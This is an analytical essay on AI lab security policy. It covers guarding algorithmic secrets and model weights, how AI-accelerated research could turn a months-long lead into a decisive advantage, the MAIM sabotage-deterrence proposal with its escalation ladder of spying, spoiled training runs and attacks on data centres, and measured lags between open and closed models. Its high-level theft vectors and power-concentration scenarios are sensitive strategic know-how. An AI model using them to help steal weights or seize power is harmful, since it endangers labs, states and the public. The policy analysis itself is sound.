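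Failed experiments may be the secrets that last longest. RAND's workshop materials mention the importance of knowing what does not work. Labs have little reason to publish their failures, and customers cannot see them in a product. Suppose ten approaches to a problem look equally promising, only one works, and each costs $20 million to test. A rival that tests them in random order will need 5.5 attempts on average. A list of the nine failures would save it an average of 4.5 attempts, or $90 million, as much as being told which approach works. The list can go out of date, though, since an approach that fails on a small model sometimes works on a larger one.

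Aschenbrenner's historical example also involves a missing experimental result. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and found that graphite might work in a reactor. Fellow physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In early 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Germany and wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable. With no published figure to check against, the German project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says this doomed the project, although historians disagree about how much the mistake mattered. The example shows that a capable rival can look for a result and miss it, so a lab should not assume that others will soon rediscover what it knows.

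### Whether a lab can pick them out and guard them

Recipes and experiment records are usually long documents or large codebases, so labs can store them centrally and watch for copying, much as they would with weights. Short ideas are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend, since some of the most valuable take only a few sentences to explain. They conclude that a lab may not be able to rely on protecting a few obvious items. They based this judgement on examples and expert opinion, and did not try to measure the value of individual secrets.

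They also identified 44 ways to steal secrets, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier list of ways to steal model weights. The other six include reading someone's screen over their shoulder, recruiting former employees, and coaxing information out of a researcher in conversation. The experts they consulted thought even amateurs could manage several of the 44, such as using exposed passwords or deceiving staff.

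Aschenbrenner was more optimistic. He thought that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the important implementation details of a given breakthrough, so the lab could vet those people, separate them from other teams and monitor them closely. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which trade using mathematical models. People at these firms had told him that they could destroy their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet the firms keep their secrets.

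The comparison is limited because trading firms, unlike AI labs, do not sell their methods to the public as a product. They also worry mostly about competitors, while AI labs face state intelligence agencies too. Aschenbrenner accepted that more people would know a breakthrough's basic idea than its details. His plan therefore protects recipes better than it protects the few valuable lines that Amodei described, unless those lines make sense only to people who know the rest of the system.

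He accepted that security would slow research, by perhaps 10%. A single lab might not want to slow down while its competitors did not, but he thought the country would be better off if every lab did. He argued that keeping an advantage that grows at 90% of its former speed is better than having all of it stolen. This assumes that without the extra security rivals would get everything immediately. If they would get only some of the secrets, or get them several months late, the lab gains less from accepting the 10% slowdown.

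Guarding only the best secrets would cost less, but a lab would have to recognise them in time. It can measure some improvements immediately by checking how much computing power they save, but this works less well for ideas whose main use comes later. The 2017 experiments with video games gave little sign that the same technique would help turn language models into popular products. A lab could instead guard everything recent for a few months, then relax the rules for methods that competitors have found or its own researchers have replaced.

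Fewer people have worked on protecting secrets than on protecting weights. RAND published its framework for secrets in July 2026, two years after the one for weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how AI developers could secure algorithmic secrets as an open research question. Labs may therefore have cheap improvements left to make. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many ISL2 measures, such as security training for staff and a proper procedure for when employees leave, cost little compared with the protection they give.

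## The case that a lead of a few months could be decisive

Some forecasters think that short catch-up times will stop being a reason to guard weights and secrets less once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. A thief would still gain only months, but three months of such research might yield as much progress as several years of ordinary research. A lab three months ahead could then have far better models than its nearest rival, and might use them to gain power that the rival could never win back.

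### What a decisive advantage is, and who expects one

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an actor as having a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A lab that takes most of the market for a year falls far short of this. The research organisation Forethought, in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), considered a peaceful route to that position, in which the country that leads in AI grows until it produces more than 99% of the world's output. Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, used a less demanding definition, under which an economic lead is decisive once it keeps widening through its own effects and the follower can do less and less to contest it.

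Few people claim outright that a three-month lead would be enough. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) imagines a leading American lab whose competitors are three to nine months behind. The lab trains its models to be especially good at AI research, hoping to outrun both China and its American rivals. Dean, who also worked on the scenario, expected the American lead of about six months to matter more from 2026, because a lead in AI that speeds up research can compound. Another co-author, Scott Alexander, compared superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to nuclear weapons in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought whoever got it first would have a strong incentive to use it right away. He also considered a case in which America is three months ahead of China.

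Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter there thought even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of "Years definitely, months maybe", provided nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Most of these claims are about countries. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* says power could end up with a single company if AI research sped up enough for the front-runner to pull very far ahead. But a lab's government could step in long before the lab dominated anyone.

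### How a multiplier stretches a lead

The progress multiplier in *AI 2027* accounts for the time researchers spend waiting for experiments as well as thinking. A lab might be three months ahead when its newest model gives it a multiplier of 10, while its rival still works at the ordinary pace. Over the next three months, the lab would make 30 months of ordinary progress and the rival would make three, so the lead would grow by 27 months, from three to 30. In general, the lead grows by the difference between the two multipliers times the number of months that difference lasts.

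| Leader's multiplier | Rival's multiplier | Leader's progress in three months | Rival's progress | Gap widens by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 4 | 1 | 12 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 10 | 1 | 30 months | 3 months | 27 months |
| 10 | 5 | 30 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 10 | 10 | 30 months | 30 months | Nothing |

At the rate Aschenbrenner assumed, a rival 30 months behind on methods needs about 18 times the leader's computing power to compensate. His rate may be too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. That is a factor of about 2.6 a year, at which the rival would need closer to ten times the leader's computing power.

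The last row of the table matters because a leader that sells access to its best model lets rivals use it to speed up their own research. In *AI 2027*, the lab releases Agent-1 but holds back its successor, Agent-2, which triples the pace of the lab's research. So the lead grows only if the lab keeps its best model in-house, and that model's weights are then what a rival most wants.

Even a tenfold multiplier on the pace of progress does not lengthen a lead in calendar time. A rival that follows the same path three months later gets its own tenfold multiplier and stays three months behind, a gap equal to 30 months of ordinary progress for as long as both keep up the pace. If the pace collapses, the gap closes quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider a sudden multiplier of 100, which would halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every 3.65 days. They expect perhaps five to ten halvings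 before diminishing returns set in. The burst would last a few weeks, and a rival three months behind could have its own burst and reach much the same plateau. A brief lead is therefore decisive only if the leader uses it before the rival follows.

Another reason to discount the headline figure of 27 months is that Kokotajlo and colleagues apply the multiplier only to better methods, which they think account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power. If progress from computing power continues at its usual pace, the leader makes 16.5 months of overall progress in three months, and the gap widens by 13.5 months.

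A tenfold multiplier also takes much more than ten times the research labour. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models research output from labour and computing power for experiments as labour^α × computing power^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1 and reflects how much labour matters. If α is 0.5, ten times the labour with the same computing power gives only about 3.2 times the research output. In an extreme case from the *AI 2027* scenario, 200,000 copies of the AI model Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times their normal speed, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast.

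### Stealing the multiplier

Under these assumptions, stealing the weights of a model that does research well speeds up the thief's research as soon as the model is running, while stealing methods doesn't speed it up until the thief's next training run. The table continues the example above, with the rival starting three months behind and the leader at a multiplier of 10.

| What the rival steals at the start | Gap in methods just after the theft | Rival's progress in three months | Gap after three months |
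|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
| All the lab's methods, once | None | 3 months | 27 months |
| Weights, with chips for a multiplier of 4 | 3 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| Weights, with chips for a multiplier of 10 | 3 months | 30 months | 3 months |

If a model can speed up research, labs have a second reason to prioritize protecting its weights, besides the computing power that went into them. The speedup also makes slow thefts worth more. A rival three months behind that takes two months to steal the weights gets the model one month sooner than it would by catching up on its own. If the model makes research ten times faster, the rival can do ten months of ordinary research in that month.

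The thief's supply of chips limits this gain, because the thief needs chips both to run the model and to test its proposals. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated that stealing Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%, almost as much as it speeds up the American lab's. This seems high, since they assumed China had about 12% of the world's AI computing power, much of it in older or smuggled chips. But the estimate is relative to China's own earlier pace, and a lab with few chips may speed up by the same proportion from a slower start.

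The benefit also shrinks when the leader moves to a new model. If the rival steals a model that triples its pace and the leader's next model quadruples the leader's own pace, then in three months the leader does 12 months of ordinary research and the rival does nine. The gap grows again, but by three months per quarter rather than the nine months it would have grown without the theft.

A steady source of methods is harder to rank. A spy who reports every month keeps the rival within a month of the leader's methods, but at a multiplier of 10 that month equals ten months of ordinary progress. In theory this is better than stealing weights for a thief with few chips, whose gap grew to 21 months in the table. In practice the rival can't use most of the methods until it trains its next model, and the leader keeps advancing in the meantime. In the scenario, Russian spies routinely steal secrets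 from American labs, but Russia has almost no use for them because it has no serious AI project.

In *AI 2027*, the worst threat to the fictional lab changes from losing its secrets in early 2025 to losing its weights by early 2026. Aschenbrenner expected a similar change once models could do AI research by themselves. Some safety researchers argue that a lab whose AI makes research ten times faster needs WSL5 for its weights, and would soon need the same protection for its secrets and a way to stop intruders from running its models on the lab's own chips.

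A lab could not put that protection in place quickly. Dean forecast that going from WSL3 to WSL5 would take about 12 months, even if the American government made it a top priority. At a multiplier of 10, the lab would do ten years of ordinary research in that time, with defences that a determined state could probably breach.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The scenario puts the leading lab's multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026. Nobody outside the labs can check that figure against a real one. Cunningham and colleagues' list of the field's biggest unknowns includes how fast methods improve inside labs and what share of technical advances AI produces.

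There is better evidence that researchers use AI heavily. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced an OpenAI chart of how much its median researcher spends on coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Spending rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guessed that the last jump came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. A researcher who spends four times as much on agents may not get four times as much done.

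Several people doubt the larger claims. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected replies to Anthropic's statements about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves its own successors. Brundage, who wants labs to protect weights first, wrote that he was "not that RSI pilled". Matthew Barnett, co-founder of Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw some marketing in Anthropic's account but also a lot of sincere belief.

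Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and researchers, tried to work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when progress would keep getting faster with no more people and no more chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their simplest model with AI in it, this happens when

s + (a × b) > 1

Here s is the percentage by which the flow of new improvements rises when existing methods get 1% better, leaving aside any help from AI. It is below 1 when ideas get harder to find, and studies of industries from farming to semiconductors put it well below 1. The terms a and b describe the help from AI. When methods get 1% better, AI capabilities rise by b percent, and each 1% rise in capabilities raises the flow of improvements by a percent. If s is 0.5, for example, a × b has to exceed 0.5, or each round of improvement will be proportionally smaller than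 the last and the growth rate will fall.

To quantify this, they measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They found that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising.

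AI can still give the leader an advantage when the figure is below the threshold. If a lab's best internal model scores four points above its rival's, then at 9% a point the lab's research is about 1.4 times as productive. If all of that turned into speed, the lab would gain a little over one extra month on its rival every three months. That is much less than 27 months, but it is enough to lengthen a short lead. Below the threshold, however, the lead can't be expected to keep growing faster without further investment.

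Two of the nine work at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In a note about the paper, METR (2026) called its estimates "very loose" and a first draft. METR lists possible reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, such as shortages of data or of chips for experiments, but says that the evidence for any one of them is not overwhelming and that the two researchers cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 15% and 9% figures are close enough that a modest error in either would change the answer.

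A lab that waits for AI progress to visibly speed up before starting the year of work on WSL5 might start too late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a reproduction number for AI research, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It compares the strength of the feedback from AI improving AI with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. In this model, a lab can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be fast without any such feedback.

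### How far a speed-up could go

The most detailed forecasts concern a later stage, when AI does all the research. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI's improvements to AI software might then outpace diminishing returns, even without new chips. Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of the effect, assuming AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that this would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, so the multiplier of 10 in the example above belongs to that stage.

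They then ran many simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time.

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance of getting it within a year | Chance of getting it within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | About 60% | About 40% |
| 10 years or more | About 20% | About 10% |

On the estimates in the four-month column, a lab that reached full automation four months before anyone else would have about a 40% chance of gaining at least three years of progress before its rival could start.

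Whether progress speeds up further after the initial jump depends on a quantity they call r, roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. Each doubling of software quality takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much extra researchers working in parallel help. With r at their median of 1.2 and p at 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last, so most of the gain comes from the initial jump. With the same p, each doubling takes about 37% longer than the last if r is 0.4, the low end of their range, and about 14% less time if r is 3.6, the high end.

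Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. They hold computing power fixed, which makes the forecasts conservative. But they assume that nobody pauses to understand what the AI is doing or to check that it is safe, so a lab that used its lead for safety work would not get these gains. They cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett as doubting that such a burst would improve methods more than tenfold. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a tenfold gain is two years of progress, so even that could leave a rival that is three months behind with much worse models for a while.

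### From better models to lasting power

A lab with much better models than its rivals may not have power over them. AI research is done on computers and gives quick feedback, unlike most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI do AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could advance much faster than broad ones.

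Physical production is slower still. Forethought describes three feedback loops: better software takes months to train into new models, better chip designs take many more months to become finished chips, and new chip factories take years to build. In one scenario it finds fairly plausible, a rapid burst of software progress fades after a thousandfold improvement and is followed by slow growth in chips and factories. The leader's advantage of a few months would then run out while it waited for construction, and rivals could have their own software burst in the meantime. A leader could act sooner by hacking, which needs no new factories. In the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-2 is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and the American defence department values it because thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once.

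The economic route takes longer but has a clearer logic. Countries have mostly grown at steady rates, which keeps their relative sizes about the same. Forethought thinks AI could make growth rates rise with the size of the economy, since a country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots. Suppose a leader's economy grows at 10% a year and a rival half its size grows at 5%, with each growth rate rising in proportion to output. The leader would be three times as large as the rival after five years and 11 times as large after nine.

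Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade grow together as one bloc. A country would probably need to produce more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else, and America produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%.

Forethought finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. One of its examples is how much OpenAI revealed about reasoning models just by announcing o1. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services to manufacturers in Germany, for example, who would then make the new products there. The essay concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. That effort would include restricting what companies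 sell abroad as well as protecting weights and secrets. The LessWrong commenter was less worried, because ordinary spying and copying happen at a human pace and might be too slow to help a rival once the leader's research was moving much faster.

Rivals would also react. Sytsma simulated thousands of contests between two economies and found that, broadly, either technology spreads and the lead fades, or even a modest lead grows into dominance. The latter sometimes happens without self-improving AI, because the leader learns from using its AI widely or invests the profits in more hardware. Followers did much better when they responded while the gap was still small, and responding late achieved little if self-improving AI drove the gap. The model assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that people can deploy it reliably, so it probably overstates how quickly a lead would turn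 into economic power.

A rival that expects to lose everything in three months has reason to act before then. Alexander wondered whether China might attack American data centres rather than accept defeat. His nuclear comparison is also the best historical evidence that a brief lead is not decisive. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947, while America alone had the bomb. The American monopoly lasted four years, much longer than any lead at issue between AI labs, and America did not use it to dominate the world. Its government chose not to, and in the early years it had few bombs. A leader in AI might choose differently, but it would also need to be sure, before its rivals caught up, that its advantage worked.

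## The case that stronger security does little or speeds up the race

The arguments so far are based on the assumptions that a lab can lengthen its lead by spending on security and that a longer lead is worth having. Some people doubt that a lab can keep out a determined state. Others worry that effective security would speed up the race, because labs have more reason to race for a lead that nobody can steal.

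### Theft as the expected outcome

After DeepSeek's releases in early 2025, some people concluded that if very powerful AI arrived soon, China would be closer behind the United States than they had thought. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that he had barely changed his mind. He already expected China to steal American models and methods, so he thought it mattered less how well Chinese labs could do on their own. He thought the United States would also steal from DeepSeek if DeepSeek were ahead and kept its models closed.

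His forecast depends on how capable AI has become.

| What AI can do | Security he expected at American labs | Whether a state steals the model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up the labour in AI research tenfold | Probably WSL3 at most | Easily, if it realises the model is worth stealing |
| Outperform top human experts | Probably WSL4 at most | Probably |
| Far exceed people | Better, partly because AI helps to improve it | Probably not, though states may try harder than ever |

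If he is right, the United States and China will have much the same models for a while. They will differ in how many chips they have, how quickly they adapt what they steal and how well they use it. Greenblatt thought chips would matter most. A country with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model, so it can keep a lead even if theft is inevitable. He concluded that export controls were especially important and should cover chips for running models as well as for training them.

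DeepSeek's success changed Greenblatt's view of security a little. He thought it made security somewhat less appealing and harder to justify politically. It also suggested that Chinese labs would adapt stolen material faster, but faster adaptation makes each theft more damaging. He still considered small improvements important, and strong security before superintelligence very important.

### How strong the evidence is

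States have succeeded in stealing valuable military technology. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter's intellectual property alone. China stole many of the designs and built a similar fighter, according to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. States will also pay a great deal for a single operation. Brundage notes that the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant reportedly cost around $1 billion.

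The labs' low security ratings support the sceptics too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) blames the weak security on Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and on how easily China can pressure people with family or financial ties there. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for weakening its security requirements in 2025. Anthropic's standard for more dangerous models had required protection against theft by its employees. About a week before announcing that it had put the standard's protections in place, the company dropped that requirement for employees with any access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic called the change minor. Greenblatt was not sure it was, because outsiders didn't know how many employees had that access.

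But known thefts are a biased sample, since failed attempts rarely become public. The F-35 designs also resemble a lab's methods more than its weights, because engineers at many companies had to work from them. The atomic bomb shows the difference more clearly, since Soviet spies passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb but nobody is known to have stolen a finished weapon. Brundage points out that countries have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years guarding weapons that also have to be ready for use. The labs have not tried anything on that scale.

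RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more direct reply. It describes data centres designed to run AI models while protecting them from the most advanced states. The design splits the system into isolated parts, uses data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction) and relies on formal methods, which can prove mathematically that software meets its specification. RAND says operators could build such a centre now with proven technology. If so, it is too pessimistic to say that a finished model can't be protected. But the design covers only running a model, so a thief could still try to steal it from the data centre where the lab trained it.

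### Sabotage as a substitute for secrecy

Brundage mentions that some people, seeing how difficult security is, conclude that the best anyone can hope for may be something like the nuclear standoff between the superpowers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) works out this idea in detail. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI labs.

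*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence before it was finished. If the rival lost control of the superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, and if the rival kept control, it could dominate everyone else. Because every great power expects this sabotage, none of them can safely make a bid for dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

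The sabotage could escalate in steps. A state would start by spying on a lab's messages, devices and buildings. It might then steal the weights, secretly spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable, so the lab might not notice the interference. The state would then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

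Hendrycks and colleagues don't want labs to try to keep out a superpower. They think the attempt could take years of extreme effort and would drive away the foreign researchers the labs depend on. They say at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site.

They would rather labs defended against well-funded terrorists and against employees who might publish the weights out of conviction. They think publication could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because it would give the model to terrorists, who are much more likely than states to make biological weapons. The defenses they favor correspond roughly to RAND's WSL3, about where security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic.

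On this view, too much protection is dangerous. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences so that neither could hope to strike first and survive retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that no one will fortify data centres. They also think burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and that the total cost would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

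MAIM requires states to know what their rivals are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy at present, since one undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a messaging service, would let a state spy on most AI companies. Spying on a lab at ISL4 or ISL5 would be much harder. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM's dependence on observation is a weakness, because a state has to notice that its rival is close to superintelligence and be sure enough of it to attack. If the decisive burst of research lasts only a few weeks, the state may notice too late. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is keeping to an agreement.

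The historical evidence for MAIM is mixed. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues, in reply to critics, that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, but this is a prediction about a choice no government has yet faced. The threat of sabotage also does little for a lab that worries about its domestic competitors.

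### A bigger prize for the winner

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Peter Jordan thinks security might work and still make things worse. He imagines two extreme worlds. In the first, anyone can easily steal any model as soon as a lab has trained it. Training a model brings no profit or military advantage, so hardly anyone pays for it, and AGI arrives only if some rich group funds it as philanthropy. In the second, theft is impossible. Whoever reaches AGI first can dominate everyone else, so companies and countries have an enormous incentive to race. The real world lies between these extremes, and Jordan argues that each step towards the secure one makes racing more attractive.

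Better security also makes losing worse, because the loser can no longer steal the winner's model. Suppose two countries are racing to AGI. If only one gets it, the winner's payoff is 100 and the loser's is −100. If both get it, each receives 20.

| Chance that the loser steals the model | Value of winning | Value of losing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 | 8 | 20 |
| 50% | 60 | −40 | 100 |
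| 10% | 92 | −88 | 180 |

Cutting the chance of theft from 90% to 50% raises the chance that the theft fails from 10% to 50%, which makes winning five times as important to each country. The numbers are invented, but the importance of winning always grows in proportion to the chance that the theft fails.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a related argument in a discussion started by the user tlevin: a country that can't see inside its rival's labs might fear the worst. Two countries could be level while each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If this frightens them enough, each invests more, sees the other do the same, and invests more again. Knowing how many nuclear weapons an opponent has can prevent this kind of escalation, and Habryka suspected it would be best if major nations could access one another's models. He wasn't confident, and said he didn't know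 whether better protection against theft would make racing better or worse.

tlevin pointed out that the nuclear comparison is flawed because inspecting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country more warheads, whereas a country that steals a model can use it to build a better one. More information about a rival doesn't always ease a race either. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a game-theory paper in which faster news about a rival can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

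### Why companies invest anyway

Jordan noticed a problem with his own argument. If states can already steal the labs' models, investors should be unwilling to fund AGI, because governments would take it immediately. Yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion with the explicit goal of building AGI. He asked readers to explain this.

Part of the answer is probably that a lab can make money from a model that others also have. A foreign intelligence agency with a copy of OpenAI's weights cannot easily win over OpenAI's customers. Jordan was also puzzled that people invest in open-weight models, whose developers give the weights away. Investors may also underestimate the risk of theft. If weak security is not reducing commercial investment much, stronger security will not increase it much, though investors might have spent even more had they felt safe from theft.

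Copying can still reduce a lab's profits. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, Chinese companies could use distillation to offer models comparable to American ones at much lower prices. But protecting the weights would not stop distillation, so it would not prevent this loss. The incentive argument fits governments better than companies, because much of what a government wants from AI is an advantage over other governments, which it loses if a rival gets a copy.

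Jordan left misuse out of his argument, and accepted that people who mainly worry about it have a much stronger case for security. In his perfectly insecure world, terrorists would have the best models too. He suggested that companies might then decline to create dangerous capabilities, because they would foresee the misuse. The labs' behaviour gives little reason to expect this. Anthropic has admitted that its protections are not sufficient against state hackers, but continues to build more capable models.

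Habryka was less worried about thieves with few resources, because he thought doing something dangerous with a stolen model might take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power. Another commenter replied that someone who wants a biological weapon needs only the recipe, which the model could provide using very little computing power. Habryka answered that he considered biological weapons a far smaller danger than an AI that wipes out humanity. Anyone who takes biological weapons more seriously than he does has more reason to favor stronger security.

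### Early theft and late security

Another participant in the discussion thought Habryka should have asked when a lab gets extreme security, not whether it ever does. Suppose a lab builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, mainly for commercial reasons, and protects it badly. China steals it immediately. The American government then secures the lab, so China can't steal the next models. But China's research is now much faster, and the United States has to race to stay ahead. If strong security had come first, the United States would have had a longer lead and a better negotiating position.

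tlevin gives a similar example with numbers. In it, the leader has a model that can automate 90% of the tasks in AI research and needs eight months at full speed to reach superintelligence. Its rival has a fifth of the computing power, so even with a stolen copy of the model it would need about 40 months. But these estimates are very uncertain, and tlevin thought the leader would have to allow for the rival finishing in as little as five months. The leader would then feel it had no time to spare for safety.

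Without the theft, the rival would need at least 12 months to build an equally good model, so the leader could count on at least 17 months. The leader could use more than half of that for safety work and still finish first. The example depends on the leader planning for the worst case, because a leader who trusted the 40-month estimate would have plenty of time even after a theft.

In Greenblatt's forecast, too, states steal the early models, and security becomes good enough only in time for the most powerful ones. In that case, weak early security shortens the winner's lead along the way but does not shrink the final prize, because the winner's last model is still safe from theft. Weak security therefore reduces the incentive to race only if it lasts until the end.

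Habryka expects attempts to protect weights from states to fail. He thinks success would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security, and that attackers have a huge advantage over any system that needs internet access or that thousands of people can use. If he is right, strong security won't arrive even late, and the argument about the order of events is much weaker. RAND's data-centre design is a reason to think he is too pessimistic, at least about models that a lab only needs to run.

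Another argument is that if a lab leaves security until late, it might have to pause to install it, which would slow the race. The participant who described the early theft doubted that this would happen, and thought a pause would be more useful once a lab already had very powerful AI. Dean expected a lab to need a year to get from WSL3 to WSL5, which is another reason to start early.

### Which assets each argument affects

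The claim that theft is inevitable is more convincing for secrets than for weights, because secrets are harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still think labs can make meaningful improvements at every level. A lab that can't keep its methods from a state might still keep them from a competitor or a criminal group.

The argument that security encourages racing applies mainly to weights. Protecting methods adds less to the prize, since a thief who has only the methods still has to train a model. Even perfect protection for weights would not create Jordan's secure world, because rivals could still use distillation. According to an article in Just Security, outsiders find it hard to measure how much a distillation campaign improves a rival's models. It is therefore unclear how much of the prize would remain.

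Protecting weights but not secrets is an imperfect compromise for people who rely on mutual sabotage. Rivals could read a lab's messages to see how close it was to superintelligence without obtaining the model, but they would also learn from those messages how the lab was building it.

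## What measured lags say about leaks and independent rediscovery

How much a lab gains by keeping its weights and methods secret depends on how far behind its rivals are and how they catch up. Several organisations have measured these lags, but the reasons for them are harder to establish.

### The estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the most detailed figures, based on its Capabilities Index. In May 2026 Epoch reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

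This test is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright raises the average lag to six months. Open-weight models were eight points behind on average, and Epoch finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which implies a lag of about seven months.

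Under the stricter test, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 lagged by five months when it came out on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, and the most recent leader it beat was OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150 and lost the top place to Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. The lag would then grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared.

Comparing countries gives a different lag from comparing open and closed models, because some open-weight models are American and some leading Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In a 2026 podcast episode, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk, put the current gap at six and a half months, which it described as a comparison across dozens of AI tests. That figure may come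 from Epoch's index, which also combines many tests and gives a similar average, but 80,000 Hours does not name the index alongside it.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, from puzzles for people with some technical background to problems for experts, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Most open-weight models that AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind.

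Epoch AI's research list *Open-weight models* includes two later results. In October 2026, Epoch put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. In September, it had found a gap of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| Source | Comparison | What it tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Index of many tests | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
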